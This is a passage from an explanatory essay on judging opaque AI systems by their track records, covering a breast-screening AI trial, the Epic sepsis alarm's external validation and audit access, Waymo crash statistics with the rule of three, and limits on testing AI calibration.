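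The substitute shows how the new version scores an image but not what a radiologist would do with that score, and MASAI's results depended heavily on what radiologists did. It would also count a cancer found by the new version as a false alarm if the cancer had been too small for anyone to notice and caused no symptoms within two years. Lång and colleagues therefore consider it more important that hospitals monitor the software's performance after they install it.

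Regulators also do not ask for a new trial each time. In the United States, a developer can ask the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to authorize a plan for future changes along with the original product. The plan lists the expected changes, how the developer will test each one, and what results would be good enough. The developer can then release updates that pass these tests without applying again. The European Union's AI Act has a similar provision for systems that keep learning after their release. These arrangements are sensible for small changes, but an updated version's benefit to patients is then partly inferred. MASAI showed that one version worked for patients, and tests on images suggest that the next version scores them at least as well.

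### May doctors rely on accuracy they cannot explain?

Nobody can fully explain why Transpara gives one mammogram a 3 and another a 10. Philosophers and doctors disagree about whether this matters once a trial has shown that the system works.

The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that explanation matters less than people think. As Mattioli and Pelillo (2026) summarize his argument in *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences*, medicine often succeeds without a good causal model, by relying on tested associations, so accuracy should come before explanation. The history of medicine gives this view a lot of support. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for most of a century before anyone knew how it worked. Surgeons treating breast cancer long removed the whole breast and the muscles beneath it because a plausible theory of how the disease spread seemed to justify it, until trials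 eventually showed that smaller operations worked as well.

Mattioli and Pelillo also describe replies to London's argument. Christian Herzog holds that trust requires justification and accountability as well as accuracy. Florian Boge and Axel Mosig want medical AI to offer testable explanations tied to hypotheses about causes. Others point out that interpretable models sometimes perform as well as opaque ones. Where they do, a hospital should use the interpretable model. London's argument matters where the opaque system performs better, because choosing a worse system for its explanations could lead to more deaths.

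In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply computational reliabilism to medicine, but add that a doctor who is justified in believing an algorithm's results is not yet justified in acting on them. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of a dangerous infection in a premature baby. Out of caution, some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because antibiotics have side effects and the baby may never become ill. Both groups can accept the same prediction, and greater accuracy would not remove the disagreement as long as some risk remained on each side.

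The same gap exists in breast screening. MASAI's AI group had nine more intermediate-grade in situ cancers than the other group. Biopsies established what these were, but whether to operate depends on how each woman weighs the risk of unnecessary surgery against the risk that the cancer will spread. Durán and Jongsma conclude that doctors must be able to explain the options and their consequences to the patient, which they can do without explaining the algorithm.

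Schmidt and colleagues raise a more basic objection, that the doctor does not know the output is right. In their example, a doctor uses a reliable but opaque system to predict whether a patient's breast cancer will return, and the prediction is correct. But systems sometimes malfunction, and the doctor cannot tell whether this one has. If it had, the doctor would believe the wrong answer just as firmly. The doctor is therefore right partly by luck, and on most accounts of knowledge, a belief that is right by luck does not count as knowledge.

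This seems correct as a claim about knowledge, but it is less clear that doctors need this kind of knowledge. With or without AI, a radiologist who sends a woman home does not know that she is free of cancer. The radiologist can know that about one woman in 630 with the same result will have an interval cancer, and that the usual procedure does no better, which is enough for a reasonable decision. The point about malfunctions is stronger. In MASAI the software failed to score 0.7% of the examinations, which did no harm because the missing scores were obvious and radiologists read those images in the usual way. A fault that produced plausible but wrong scores would be far more dangerous, and a trial that finished before the fault appeared would not protect against it.

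Lim, Schaefer and Savulescu (2026), in *Critical Engagement*, accept that people can test an opaque system's accuracy and fairness, but defend transparency because it can help doctors learn. They imagine a doctor who favours one treatment while the AI recommends another. The doctor checks how the system reached its recommendation, finds that the patient's ethnicity affected it, and after looking into this learns of a genetic risk the doctor had overlooked. With an opaque system, the doctor could only accept or reject the recommendation, and would learn nothing to use with the next patient. Lim and colleagues present this as one benefit to weigh against others, such as accuracy, not as a requirement.

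MASAI's radiologists had a limited form of this benefit. In one case the software circled a tiny mass with spiky edges, and the woman turned out to have an invasive cancer 5 millimetres across. The circle did not explain the score, but it showed the radiologist where to look, and an experienced radiologist knows that spiky edges can be a sign of cancer. MASAI is therefore weaker evidence for following an unexplained verdict than it first appears. ScreenTrustCAD's result for AI alone is more direct evidence, but it measures how many cancers the software found, not what happened to the women later.

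Other critics focus on what doctors owe their patients. Bjerring and Busch, in *Artificial intelligence and patient-centered decision making*, argue that if AI systems come to outperform doctors, doctors will have a professional obligation to follow them. Doctors would then be giving patients conclusions without being able to discuss the reasons behind them. *Black-box assisted medical decisions* holds that proper care includes being able to explain a diagnosis and a recommended treatment, out of respect for the patient's dignity as well as their autonomy.

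This objection has limited force in breast screening, because the diagnosis comes from a biopsy, not the software, and the doctor can explain to the patient what the pathologist saw. The objection is much more serious for the recurrence prediction that Schmidt and colleagues describe. A patient deciding whether to have chemotherapy after surgery can't wait to see whether the cancer returns, which may take ten years, and no biopsy can show in the meantime whether the prediction is right. If the system is opaque, the only reason the doctor can give for believing it is how often it has been right about other patients.

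## The Epic sepsis alarm: opacity that comes from ownership

When a system's track record is the only reason to believe its predictions, it matters who measured that record. Hundreds of American hospitals adopted a sepsis alarm whose accuracy they knew mainly from Epic, the company that sold it.

Sepsis is a severe inflammatory response to an infection, and it damages the organs. Early treatment with antibiotics and fluids saves lives. But doctors often can't tell whether a patient has sepsis while it is developing, as Karandeep Singh of the University of Michigan explains in the university's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*.

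More than half of American hospitals keep their patient records in software from Epic Systems. The Epic Sepsis Model runs inside that software and gives every patient a new score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes. Each hospital chooses the score at which its staff get an alert.

The first version was a logistic regression, an old, fairly simple method that multiplies each input by a fixed weight and adds up the results. Anyone with the list of weights could work out a score by hand. In Jenna Burrell's terms, the model was opaque because of secrecy, not complexity. According to Ethics Unwrapped's *AI Transparency Case Study 1* (2025), Epic called the model a trade secret, which prevented independent researchers from testing it.

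Epic disputes this. Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* reports the company's statement that administrators at its customers could see the full formula and all the inputs. If so, the model was much less opaque to the hospitals using it than to outside researchers. But few hospitals published any tests. Epic also paid hospitals for using its algorithms, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic pays hospitals that use its EHR algorithms, report finds*, and Ethics Unwrapped puts the payments at up to $1 million each. Such payments make the number of hospitals using a model poor evidence that it works.

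### The test at Michigan

External validation means testing a system on data and sites that its developer did not choose. Epic built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. Discrimination is the chance that the model ranks a random patient with sepsis above one without it. Epic reported a discrimination of 0.76 to 0.83, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

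Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it at Michigan's university hospital, which was not one of the three. For 27,697 patients over 38,455 hospital stays, they compared the scores the model had already produced with which patients developed sepsis under a clinical definition. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, or 6.6%. The model's discrimination was 0.63.

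The hospital had set the alarm at a score of 6. At that setting, the model raised an alarm in 18% of all stays and still missed 67% of sepsis cases (1,709). It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics, the group it had the best chance of helping.

Epic replied that the hospital had chosen a low threshold, suitable for a team that wants to catch as many cases as possible, and that a higher one would produce fewer false alarms. This is true, but a higher threshold would have missed more than 67% of the cases. It also could not have changed the model's discrimination, which does not depend on where a hospital sets the alarm.

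### How many alarms are right

The share of alarms that are right (the precision) depends on the sensitivity, the specificity and how common sepsis is among the patients (the base rate).

At Michigan, the model raised an alarm for 843 of the 2,552 stays with sepsis, a sensitivity of 33%. It also raised one for 6,128 of the 35,903 stays without sepsis, or 17%, so its specificity was 83%. Of its 6,971 alarms, 12% were right, so staff had to assess about eight patients to find one with sepsis.

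The general formula is

precision = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

Suppose a smaller hospital installs the same model and gets the same sensitivity and specificity, but only 2% of its patients develop sepsis. True alarms then cover 0.33 × 0.02 = 0.0066 of all patients, and false alarms cover 0.17 × 0.98 = 0.1666. The precision is under 4%, so staff would have to assess about 26 flagged patients to find one case. The model is no worse at telling patients apart, but a larger share of its alarms are false because fewer patients have sepsis.

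The model's alarms can be less reliable at hospitals where sepsis is rarer. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, tested its second version in a group of Massachusetts hospitals. Its discrimination was 0.88 at the academic hospitals, where 3.9% of patients had sepsis, and 0.89 at two small "critical access" hospitals, where 0.9% did. But a summary of its precision across all thresholds was 0.25 at the academic hospitals and 0.12 at the small ones. At one threshold, the model caught 82.4% of sepsis cases across the group and wrongly flagged 19.3% of the other patients. If those rates held at every site, about 15% of alarms would be right at the academic hospitals and about 4% at the small ones.

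However, where the base rate is low, patients with sepsis are often easier to tell from those without it, which tends to raise precision. According to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, the first version did worse at hospitals with more sepsis, perhaps because sepsis is hard to distinguish from the other problems of very sick patients. Among the nine hospitals in that study, discrimination was 0.54 at one where 12% of patients had sepsis and 0.72 at one where 4% did. A hospital therefore has to measure its own sensitivity and specificity, as well as its base rate, to work out its precision.

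### Why Epic's own test looked better

Singh disagreed with Epic about what to count as sepsis and when it began, but did not accuse Epic of calculating incorrectly. This was therefore a specification error, much like the ones in formal mathematics.

Epic's developers had identified sepsis from hospital billing codes. Andrew Wong told MedCity News (2021) that they had essentially trained the model to find patients who would be billed for sepsis. A patient whose sepsis everybody overlooked has no such code, so a test based on the codes counts an alarm for her as a mistake and the lack of one as a success. Such a test gives a model no credit for finding the cases that doctors miss, which is the main reason to buy one.

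The developers also dated the start of sepsis to the moment a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory work. Other researchers use clinical criteria instead, but patients often meet those after treatment has started. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics, the patient's score jumps at 12:15, and her test results meet the criteria at three. A researcher who counts every score before three will record almost three hours' warning, although the doctor already suspected sepsis when the score rose.

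In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) measured how much this matters by changing only which scores they counted in 77,582 hospital stays at Michigan, 4.9% of which involved sepsis.

| Scores counted | Discrimination | Sensitivity | Alarms that were right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, up to discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
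| Only those before any sign of treatment as well | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

The signs of treatment were orders for antibiotics, fluids, blood cultures or a lactate test. In 85% of the sepsis cases, at least one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. When scores from after these orders were excluded, the model did no better than chance. Staff picking patients at random would also have been right about 5% of the time.

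One likely reason is that the model's inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who prescribes them usually suspects an infection already, so the model could score well by reflecting that suspicion. But this probably explains only part of the drop. Kamran and colleagues built a simple model that used no doctors' orders, only data such as vital signs and past visits. Its discrimination also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, when they counted only scores from before treatment. Sepsis is hard to predict early because the record contains less information at that stage.

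### Later studies and a second version

Studies elsewhere confirmed that the first version was weaker than Epic had reported. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model*, found a sensitivity of 14.7% in two county emergency departments and a median warning time of zero minutes. Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*, combined three studies and found an average discrimination of 0.65, with a confidence interval of 0.61 to 0.70, entirely below Epic's range. Two of the three studies used overlapping patients from Michigan, so the evidence is a little weaker than three separate studies would provide, but the third covered nine other hospitals.

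TechTarget's *Epic clinical decision support tools show modest performance* reports that Epic said such studies had mostly tested its older models. Epic had released a second version in 2022, which uses many decision trees instead of the weighted sum. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reports that Epic adopted a more widely accepted definition of when sepsis starts, relied less on antibiotic orders, and recommended that each hospital train the model on its own patients. These changes address the main criticisms fairly directly.

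They also seem to have worked. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 patient visits at four health systems that had trained the new version locally. For comparison, the researchers set the alarm at each site to catch 60% of cases.

| Health system | Visits with sepsis | Score that triggers the alarm | Discrimination | Specificity | Alarms that were right |
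|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon | 6.4% | 29 | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory (Georgia) | 3.5% | 37 | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth (Ohio) | 1.8% | 35 | 0.92 | 96% | 20% |

The new version beat the old one at every site. Its discrimination stayed between 0.80 and 0.90 even when the researchers counted only scores from before there were signs that doctors suspected sepsis. MetroHealth had the fewest cases but not the lowest precision, because the alarm's specificity there was high. With Michigan's specificity, only about 6% of MetroHealth's alarms would have been right.

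The figures leave out patients who developed sepsis in their first hour, before a blood count was available, because Epic advises against using the scores at that point. At Michigan this excluded 30% of sepsis cases, so the alarm's 60% detection rate there falls to about 42% when all cases are counted. There was little time to predict sepsis in those patients, but a hospital can't rely on the alarm to catch them.

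The result also depends on what counts as one prediction. Researchers usually take the highest score in each patient's stay, but staff see scores all day. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested the new version without local training at three hospitals in the Boston area. When they judged it once per patient, its discrimination was 0.86 and 14.5% of alarms were right. When they instead checked, hour by hour, whether sepsis followed within eight hours of a score, discrimination fell to 0.62 and precision to 4%, or 24 false alarms for every true one. Silencing the alarm for eight hours after each alert, as many hospitals do to spare their staff, reduced discrimination to 0.53, probably because early false alarms suppressed later ones that would have been right.

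Which count is more useful depends on how staff respond to the alerts. The per-patient figures suit a team that assesses each flagged patient once and keeps watching them, while the hourly figures are closer to what a nurse who has to answer every alert will experience. The number of true cases also depends on how sepsis is defined. Dutta and colleagues applied three standard definitions to the same 198,494 visits and found 5,832 cases under one and 2,366 under another, with discrimination ranging from 0.85 to 0.94.

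Even after better evidence appeared, more than 100 health care organizations were still using the first version in August 2025, while 95 were running the second. Studies of whether the alarm helps patients have also had mixed results. Epic (2021) publicized one that found faster antibiotics and better outcomes, while Kamran and colleagues cited another that found no change in the time to antibiotics.

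### How much an outside auditor needs to see

Disclosure can remove opacity that comes from secrecy, but it is less clear how much the owner has to disclose. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, auditors can only submit inputs and study the outputs. White-box access lets them inspect the system's inner workings, including its weights, and modify the system. "Outside-the-box" access covers surrounding information, such as documentation, training data and the developer's own test results.

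Casper and colleagues argue that auditors need access to more than a system's outputs. An AI system can receive far more inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss rare failures. With outputs alone, they also cannot study the system's parts separately. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even though its reasoning is biased, and a developer who knows the test in advance can adjust the outputs on the test cases without fixing the fault. With more access, auditors can search for failures more efficiently and trace them to the data or to the developer's decisions.

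*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later in 2024, treats black-box access as the minimum auditors need. It argues that outputs give concrete evidence of how a particular system behaves, whatever is inside it, and that black-box access carries less risk than deeper access. It does not settle when auditors need more.

The sepsis model is a useful test of both positions, because researchers eventually learned what was wrong with it.

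| Access | What it would have revealed about the first version | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs, matched with patient records | the 67% of cases missed, the false alarms, and the failure before treatment | staff time, and patients already exposed to the alarm |
| Documentation | billing codes as the outcome, onset dated by doctors' actions, antibiotics as an input | a little reading, and disclosure by Epic |
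| Training data | how far accuracy fell at the original sites under a better definition | protecting the privacy of some 405,000 records |
| Full internal access | the exact weight on antibiotics and every other input | the risk that a rival copies the formula |

The alarm's outputs revealed a great deal about it. Michigan's records already held the scores, so Kamran and colleagues only had to pull and analyse the data (Medical Xpress, 2024). But they also had the patients' records, which showed who developed sepsis and when doctors acted. An auditor who could only submit invented patients might have discovered that adding an antibiotic order raised the score, but could not have learned how often the alarm was right. Real outputs exist only after a hospital installs the model, so the main failure came to light after hundreds of hospitals had installed it.

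A statistician who read in the documentation that the outcome was a billing code and that antibiotics were an input would have had good reason to doubt the reported accuracy before any hospital switched the model on. This supports Casper and colleagues' argument for access to the information surrounding a model. It gives less support to their argument for access to inner workings, because the weights would have added only detail and would not have shown how many alarms were right. That argument fits large general-purpose systems better, since they may have harmful abilities that never appear in ordinary use.

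Companies object that giving auditors deeper access endangers trade secrets and security. Casper and colleagues quote Google, which told the European Union in 2021 that there would always be better ways to verify a system's performance than access to its source code, such as auditing inputs and outputs. Casper and colleagues propose safeguards, including interfaces that let auditors run tests on a model without copying it, secure rooms, and legal duties like those of auditors in other industries. These would reduce the risk of a leak but not remove it.

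The secrecy objection is weak for the sepsis model. By Epic's own account, administrators at its 170 customers could already read the formula. If so, showing it to a few auditors bound by confidentiality would have added little risk. The security objection is even weaker, because a thief could do little harm with a list of weights for predicting sepsis. Both objections are stronger for a model whose weights are worth billions or could help someone build a weapon.

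Disclosure also helps only if the documents contain the right information. Stanford HAI describes a study that found little in the documentation of widely used hospital models about whether anyone had tested them for fairness, long-term reliability or usefulness. No document can replace a local test, because hospitals now train the second version on their own patients and each ends up with a slightly different model.

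Local tests require staff, money and enough patients with sepsis. STAT's *This Ohio Health System Tested an AI Tool to Predict Sepsis* (2025) describes how technical staff have to rebuild the connections that feed live patient data into a model, and how hard it is, without a large investment, for community hospitals to show that early alerts change anything. The two small hospitals in Dutta and colleagues' study had 102 cases of sepsis between them in five and a half months. To measure a sensitivity of around 60% to within five percentage points, they would need about 370 cases, which would take about 20 months, and by then Epic might have released another version.

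## Driverless cars: how many error-free trials show that a failure is rare

Sepsis is common enough for a large hospital to measure an alarm's mistakes within months. Road deaths are much rarer. American drivers cover about 90 million miles for each death, so a driverless car could travel many miles without a fatal crash and still be more dangerous than a human driver.

People have to judge driverless cars by how often they fail, which is hard to measure when failures are very rare. A car makes many decisions a second, and nobody can check that each one is safe before the car acts on it. Reading the software wouldn't show whether the car is safe either, because the software relies on neural networks.

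### The rule of three

Suppose a machine fails with probability p on each trial, and the trials are independent, meaning that a failure on one doesn't change the chance of a failure on another. The chance of completing one trial without a failure is 1 − p, and the chance of completing n trials without one is (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the machine has had no failures in n trials, a large p is hard to believe, because it would have made such a clean run very unlikely. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p that gives a clean run a chance of exactly 5%:

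(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = −2.996. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost the same as −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if a system completes n independent trials without a failure, the 95% upper confidence bound on its failure rate is about 3/n. After 100 such trials, the bound is about 3% (the exact figure is 2.95%). Lowering it to one in a million takes about three million trials without a failure.

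The bound means that any failure rate above 3/n would produce n trials without a failure less than 5% of the time. It doesn't mean that the failure rate has a 95% probability of being below 3/n. A clean record shows that a machine is no worse than a human once it covers enough trials that a human would fail three times on average. One failure in n trials raises the bound to about 4.7/n, and two raise it to about 6.3/n.

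### From trials to miles

*Driving to Safety* (Kalra and Paddock, 2016) applies this reasoning to driverless cars by treating each mile as a trial. In 2013, 32,719 people died on American roads, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles driven. A fleet would therefore have to drive about 275 million miles (3 divided by that rate) without a death to show that it was no worse than human drivers.

Showing that driverless cars are safer than human drivers takes much longer. If they caused 20% fewer deaths per mile, they would cause about 43 deaths over 5 billion miles, compared with about 54 for human drivers. Chance typically shifts a count of 43 by about 6.6, its square root, so the gap of 11 is just large enough to be statistically significant. A 5-billion-mile study would still have only a 50% chance of detecting the improvement. Raising that chance to 80% would take 11 billion miles.

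| What the miles must show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worse than human drivers, if no failures occur | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| The fleet's own rate, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| 20% better than human drivers | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Showing a 5% reduction in deaths would take 215 billion miles of driving. Google's fleet had 55 cars at the time, and Kalra and Paddock calculated that even 100 cars driving day and night would need about 500 years to cover 11 billion miles. They concluded that developers could not establish the cars' safety by test-driving them before release.

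A large improvement is easier to detect. If driverless cars really caused 80% fewer deaths than human drivers, about 580 million miles would probably be enough to show that they were safer. Human drivers would cause an average of 6.3 deaths over that distance, so two or fewer deaths would be statistically significant evidence that the driverless fleet was safer. The fleet would have about an 87% chance of having two or fewer.

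### What 271 million miles have shown

Google's project became Waymo, which now has about 4,000 vehicles and offers rides in more than ten American cities, according to Infobae's *Los carros Waymo sin conductor de Google lograron 82% menos accidentes* (2026). Waymo has published crash data up to June 2026, covering 271.3 million miles without a human driver in five of those areas. The counts below are calculated from its published percentages.

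| Type of crash | Waymo | Human drivers over the same distance | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | about 3 | about 58 | 95% |
| Airbag opened in any vehicle | about 80 | about 437 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | about 183 | about 1,024 | 82% |

Three serious crashes are few, but they are enough to indicate a rate below the human figure of 58 over the same distance. At the 95% level, three crashes are compatible with a true average of up to 7.75, which would still be 87% below the human figure.

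Waymo estimates the human figures from police records in the same areas, giving more weight to the districts where its cars drive most. It also raises the figure for injuries, because people fail to report an estimated 32% of injury crashes to the police. Without this correction the reduction would still be about 74%, so the conclusion doesn't depend on it. Waymo doesn't correct the airbag figures in this way, which if anything favours the human drivers.

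Waymo chose these methods to assess its own product, so an outside analysis is valuable. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) describes an analysis by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research body funded by American car insurers. Its researchers took the crash reports companies filed with the federal government from 2021 to 2024, removed duplicates, and kept only crashes that a reasonable person would have reported to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes in about 50 million driverless miles. That is 1.28 per million miles, compared with 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). Waymo's cars also had 81% fewer injury crashes than human drivers, very close to the company's own figure.

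The institute found 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix but only 35% fewer in San Francisco, where Waymo reports 90% fewer injury crashes. The institute's and Waymo's figures cover different years and kinds of crash, and Waymo's benchmark allows for the busier streets its cars use, but the gap shows how much the choice of comparison can matter.

The institute's check was also only partly independent, because Waymo filed the crash reports, as the law requires, and supplied the mileage voluntarily. Other companies don't disclose their mileage, so outsiders can't calculate their crash rates. As with Epic's alarm, the opacity comes from secrecy.

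Newer cars explain little of Waymo's advantage over human drivers, though some critics argue that it may mostly reflect modern automatic braking because the human average includes old cars. In a study of 25 million miles with the insurer Swiss Re, Waymo's cars led to 92% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general and 90% fewer than those from model years 2018 to 2021. Critics also object that the human average includes distracted drivers. The study did not separate out sober, attentive drivers, and Waymo says that nobody has the mileage data to do so.

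There is strong evidence that Waymo's cars have fewer injury and airbag crashes than human drivers on the same city streets, but the comparison doesn't yet cover motorways. According to *Data: Waymo robotaxis in Phoenix crash less than humans*, Waymo paused its motorway service in May 2026 to improve how its cars handle construction sites.

### Why the data do not settle the question of deaths

At 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause about three deaths in 271 million miles. Even if no one had died in a crash with a Waymo car, the record would only just be long enough to be informative under the rule of three. Waymo accepts that it has too few miles for a statistically significant result on deaths and does not report them separately.

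Waymo's record also includes deaths that may or may not count as failures. In September 2025 a motorcyclist ran into the back of a Waymo car and fell into the road, where another car hit and killed him, then drove off. If this doesn't count as a failure, the upper bound on Waymo's rate is 1.11 deaths per 100 million miles. If it does, the bound is about 1.75, and Waymo would need about 435 million miles with no further death to bring it down to the human rate of 2013. A death in Dallas in August 2026 raises the same problem. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that another car struck the man first, throwing him against a Waymo car in the opposite lane.

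Leaving out such deaths because Waymo was not to blame would bias the comparison in Waymo's favor, since the human rate includes blameless drivers too. But comparing every death that involves a Waymo car with the human rate of 1.09 would bias it against Waymo. Suppose two cars each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles of driving, but each car has crashed once in 100 miles. If one of the cars is a robotaxi and analysts count only its miles, it appears to crash twice as often as average, although both cars have the same record. Using the wrong rate would be a specification error, and with so few deaths it could reverse the conclusion.

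The human rate also varies from year to year. *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts it between 1.1 and 1.4 deaths per 100 million miles since 2014. At the 2022 rate of 1.34, a fleet would need only about 224 million miles without a death. But the national rate includes country roads and motorways, where Waymo's miles provide little or no evidence, so neither figure is quite the right benchmark.

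### Counting injuries instead of deaths

Because deaths are so rare, analysts often count something more common instead. After Kalra and Paddock's report came out, the safety engineer Peter Bishop (2016) suggested in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that analysts count crashes. He argued that driverless cars would still have the seat belts and airbags that keep many crashes from becoming fatal, so about a million crash-free miles would be enough. Thomas (2016) replied that this holds only if the cars drive under the same range and frequency of conditions as the human drivers.

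Injury crashes are also a good proxy for deaths only if about the same proportion of them are fatal for driverless cars as for human drivers. In 2013, American roads had about 70 reported injuries for every death. Waymo's 82% reduction in injury crashes implies fewer deaths unless its injury crashes are more than about 5.6 times as likely to be fatal as those of human drivers. That would be a very large difference, so the injury data provide some evidence about deaths.

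The proportion could well change somewhat, because driverless cars have a different mix of crashes. Waymo had 96% fewer injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions than expected (15 rather than 404), but only 48% fewer in which one vehicle hit another from behind (88 rather than 169). As *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) points out, a type of crash that falls by more than the total makes up a smaller share of those that remain. The change might favour Waymo, since speeding and drunkenness contribute to many of the deaths in crashes involving human drivers, and its cars are designed to avoid both. But a rare software fault that made a car fail to brake at speed could have the opposite effect, because it would add few crashes but many deaths.

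Serious injuries are a closer proxy for deaths than injuries in general, but a change that turned serious injuries into deaths would look like an improvement if only the injuries were counted. Waymo avoids this by including deaths in the same category. However, this category can't show that deaths have fallen, because it contains only about three crashes and only about three deaths would be expected from human drivers.

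Waymo also reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, in simulation, with its software replacing one of the drivers. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started the conflict, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. This is reasonable evidence that the cars would prevent many of the deaths that human drivers cause, but it doesn't show how many deaths only a driverless car would cause.

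All of these figures pool many versions of the software, because dividing the miles by version would leave too few for a comparison. The fleet now drives about 50 million miles in three months. If one version drove that far without a death, the upper bound on its death rate would be 6 per 100 million miles, more than five times the human rate. People have to infer the current version's safety partly from its predecessors, as they do with an updated cancer detector. Waymo uses other evidence, set out in a document called a safety case, to decide whether to release each version, and later checks that process against the crash data.

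### Failure rates that no test can reach

Engineers who build aircraft software faced a much more severe version of this problem decades ago. Some safety-critical systems must fail less than once in a billion hours. By the rule of three, confirming this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure, or about 342,000 years. Even with a thousand copies running at once, the test would take about 342 years.

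Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, argued that requirements like this are often impossible to demonstrate, even when engineers might be able to meet them. Someone who starts with no idea of the failure rate, and treats every value as equally plausible, should conclude after t hours without a failure that the chance of another t hours without one is only 50%. A year of perfect operation therefore gives only a 50% chance of another, which is far too low for an aircraft.

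Running two separately written programs side by side, so that the system fails only if both do, reduces the testing needed if the programs fail independently. If each runs for 100,000 hours without a failure, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3 in 100,000 per hour, and multiplying the two bounds gives less than one in a billion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult cases, so the multiplication may not be valid. Confirming by testing that the two programs fail together that rarely would take another three billion hours.

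Strigini and Fenton (1996), in *Rigorously Assessing Software Reliability and Safety*, concluded that it was still impossible to soundly demonstrate very high dependability before software went into use. Such software may still be safe, but confidence in it has to come largely from elsewhere, such as its design, mathematical proofs about parts of the code, or years of service by similar systems.

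A mailing-list discussion among safety engineers, *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, makes the same point about Kalra and Paddock. People know something about a car before it goes on the road, so test driving should be judged by how much it adds to their existing confidence. Suppose a new car has either an excellent death rate of 0.1 per 100 million miles or a very bad one of 3. Driving 100 million miles without a death is about 18 times as likely if the car is excellent. Engineers who were 90% sure beforehand that it was excellent should now be more than 99% sure. Sceptics who thought this 10% likely should now think it about 67% likely. Both groups have reasoned correctly from the same evidence, but they still disagree about whether to allow the car on the road.

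### The Verification Tax

Tests of AI systems that answer questions also contain fewer errors to learn from as the systems improve. Wang (2026), in *The Verification Tax*, studies how this affects tests of calibration. Testers usually group a system's answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The calibration error is the average gap between these two figures across the groups.

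The size of the groups matters. In a wide group, overconfidence in some answers can cancel underconfidence in others. In a narrow group, there are few answers and chance has a large effect. With B groups, the error from their width is about L/B, where L is a limit on how quickly the gap can change as confidence changes. The error from chance is about √(error rate × B/m), where m is the number of test questions with known answers. The best compromise makes the two errors equal, which leaves an uncertainty of about

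(L × error rate / m)^(1/3)

The uncertainty shrinks with the cube root of the number of questions, so halving it takes eight times as many questions. Wang proves that, in the worst case, no method that uses a random sample of questions can do better by more than a constant factor and a small logarithmic factor.

MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice test, has 14,042 questions. For a model that gets 15% of them wrong, with L equal to 1, the best number of groups is about 45 and the uncertainty in calibration error is 2.2 percentage points. That figure is only a rough guide, because it treats the unknown constant as 1. With this much uncertainty, the test could not confirm a developer's claim that calibration error had fallen from 4% to 3%. The comparable margin for the model's accuracy is about 0.6 percentage points.

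Some of Wang's headlines are stronger than these theorems justify. One headline is that better models are harder to audit. If a model's error rate falls from 15% to 5%, however, the uncertainty on MMLU also falls, from 2.2 to 1.5 points. The uncertainty grows only relative to the error rate, since 1.5 is a larger fraction of 5 than 2.2 is of 15. The headline therefore holds only when testers want more precision from a better system, as they often do.

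Another of Wang's main claims is that a system's evaluation of itself provides "zero information" about its calibration. The proof uses two hypothetical worlds in which a model gives the same answers with the same confidence. Its confidence is perfectly calibrated in one world and badly wrong in the other. A method that doesn't use the correct answers can't distinguish these worlds, so it must make a large error in at least one of them. This is true, but it is a worst case that rules out any prior knowledge of how confidence relates to truth. In Wang's data, the models' confidence did predict which answers were right, with correlations between 0.55 and 0.95. Confidence predicted the size of the calibration gap less well, with correlations of 0.39 to 0.53 on MMLU. Most of these were not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the true correlations are zero.

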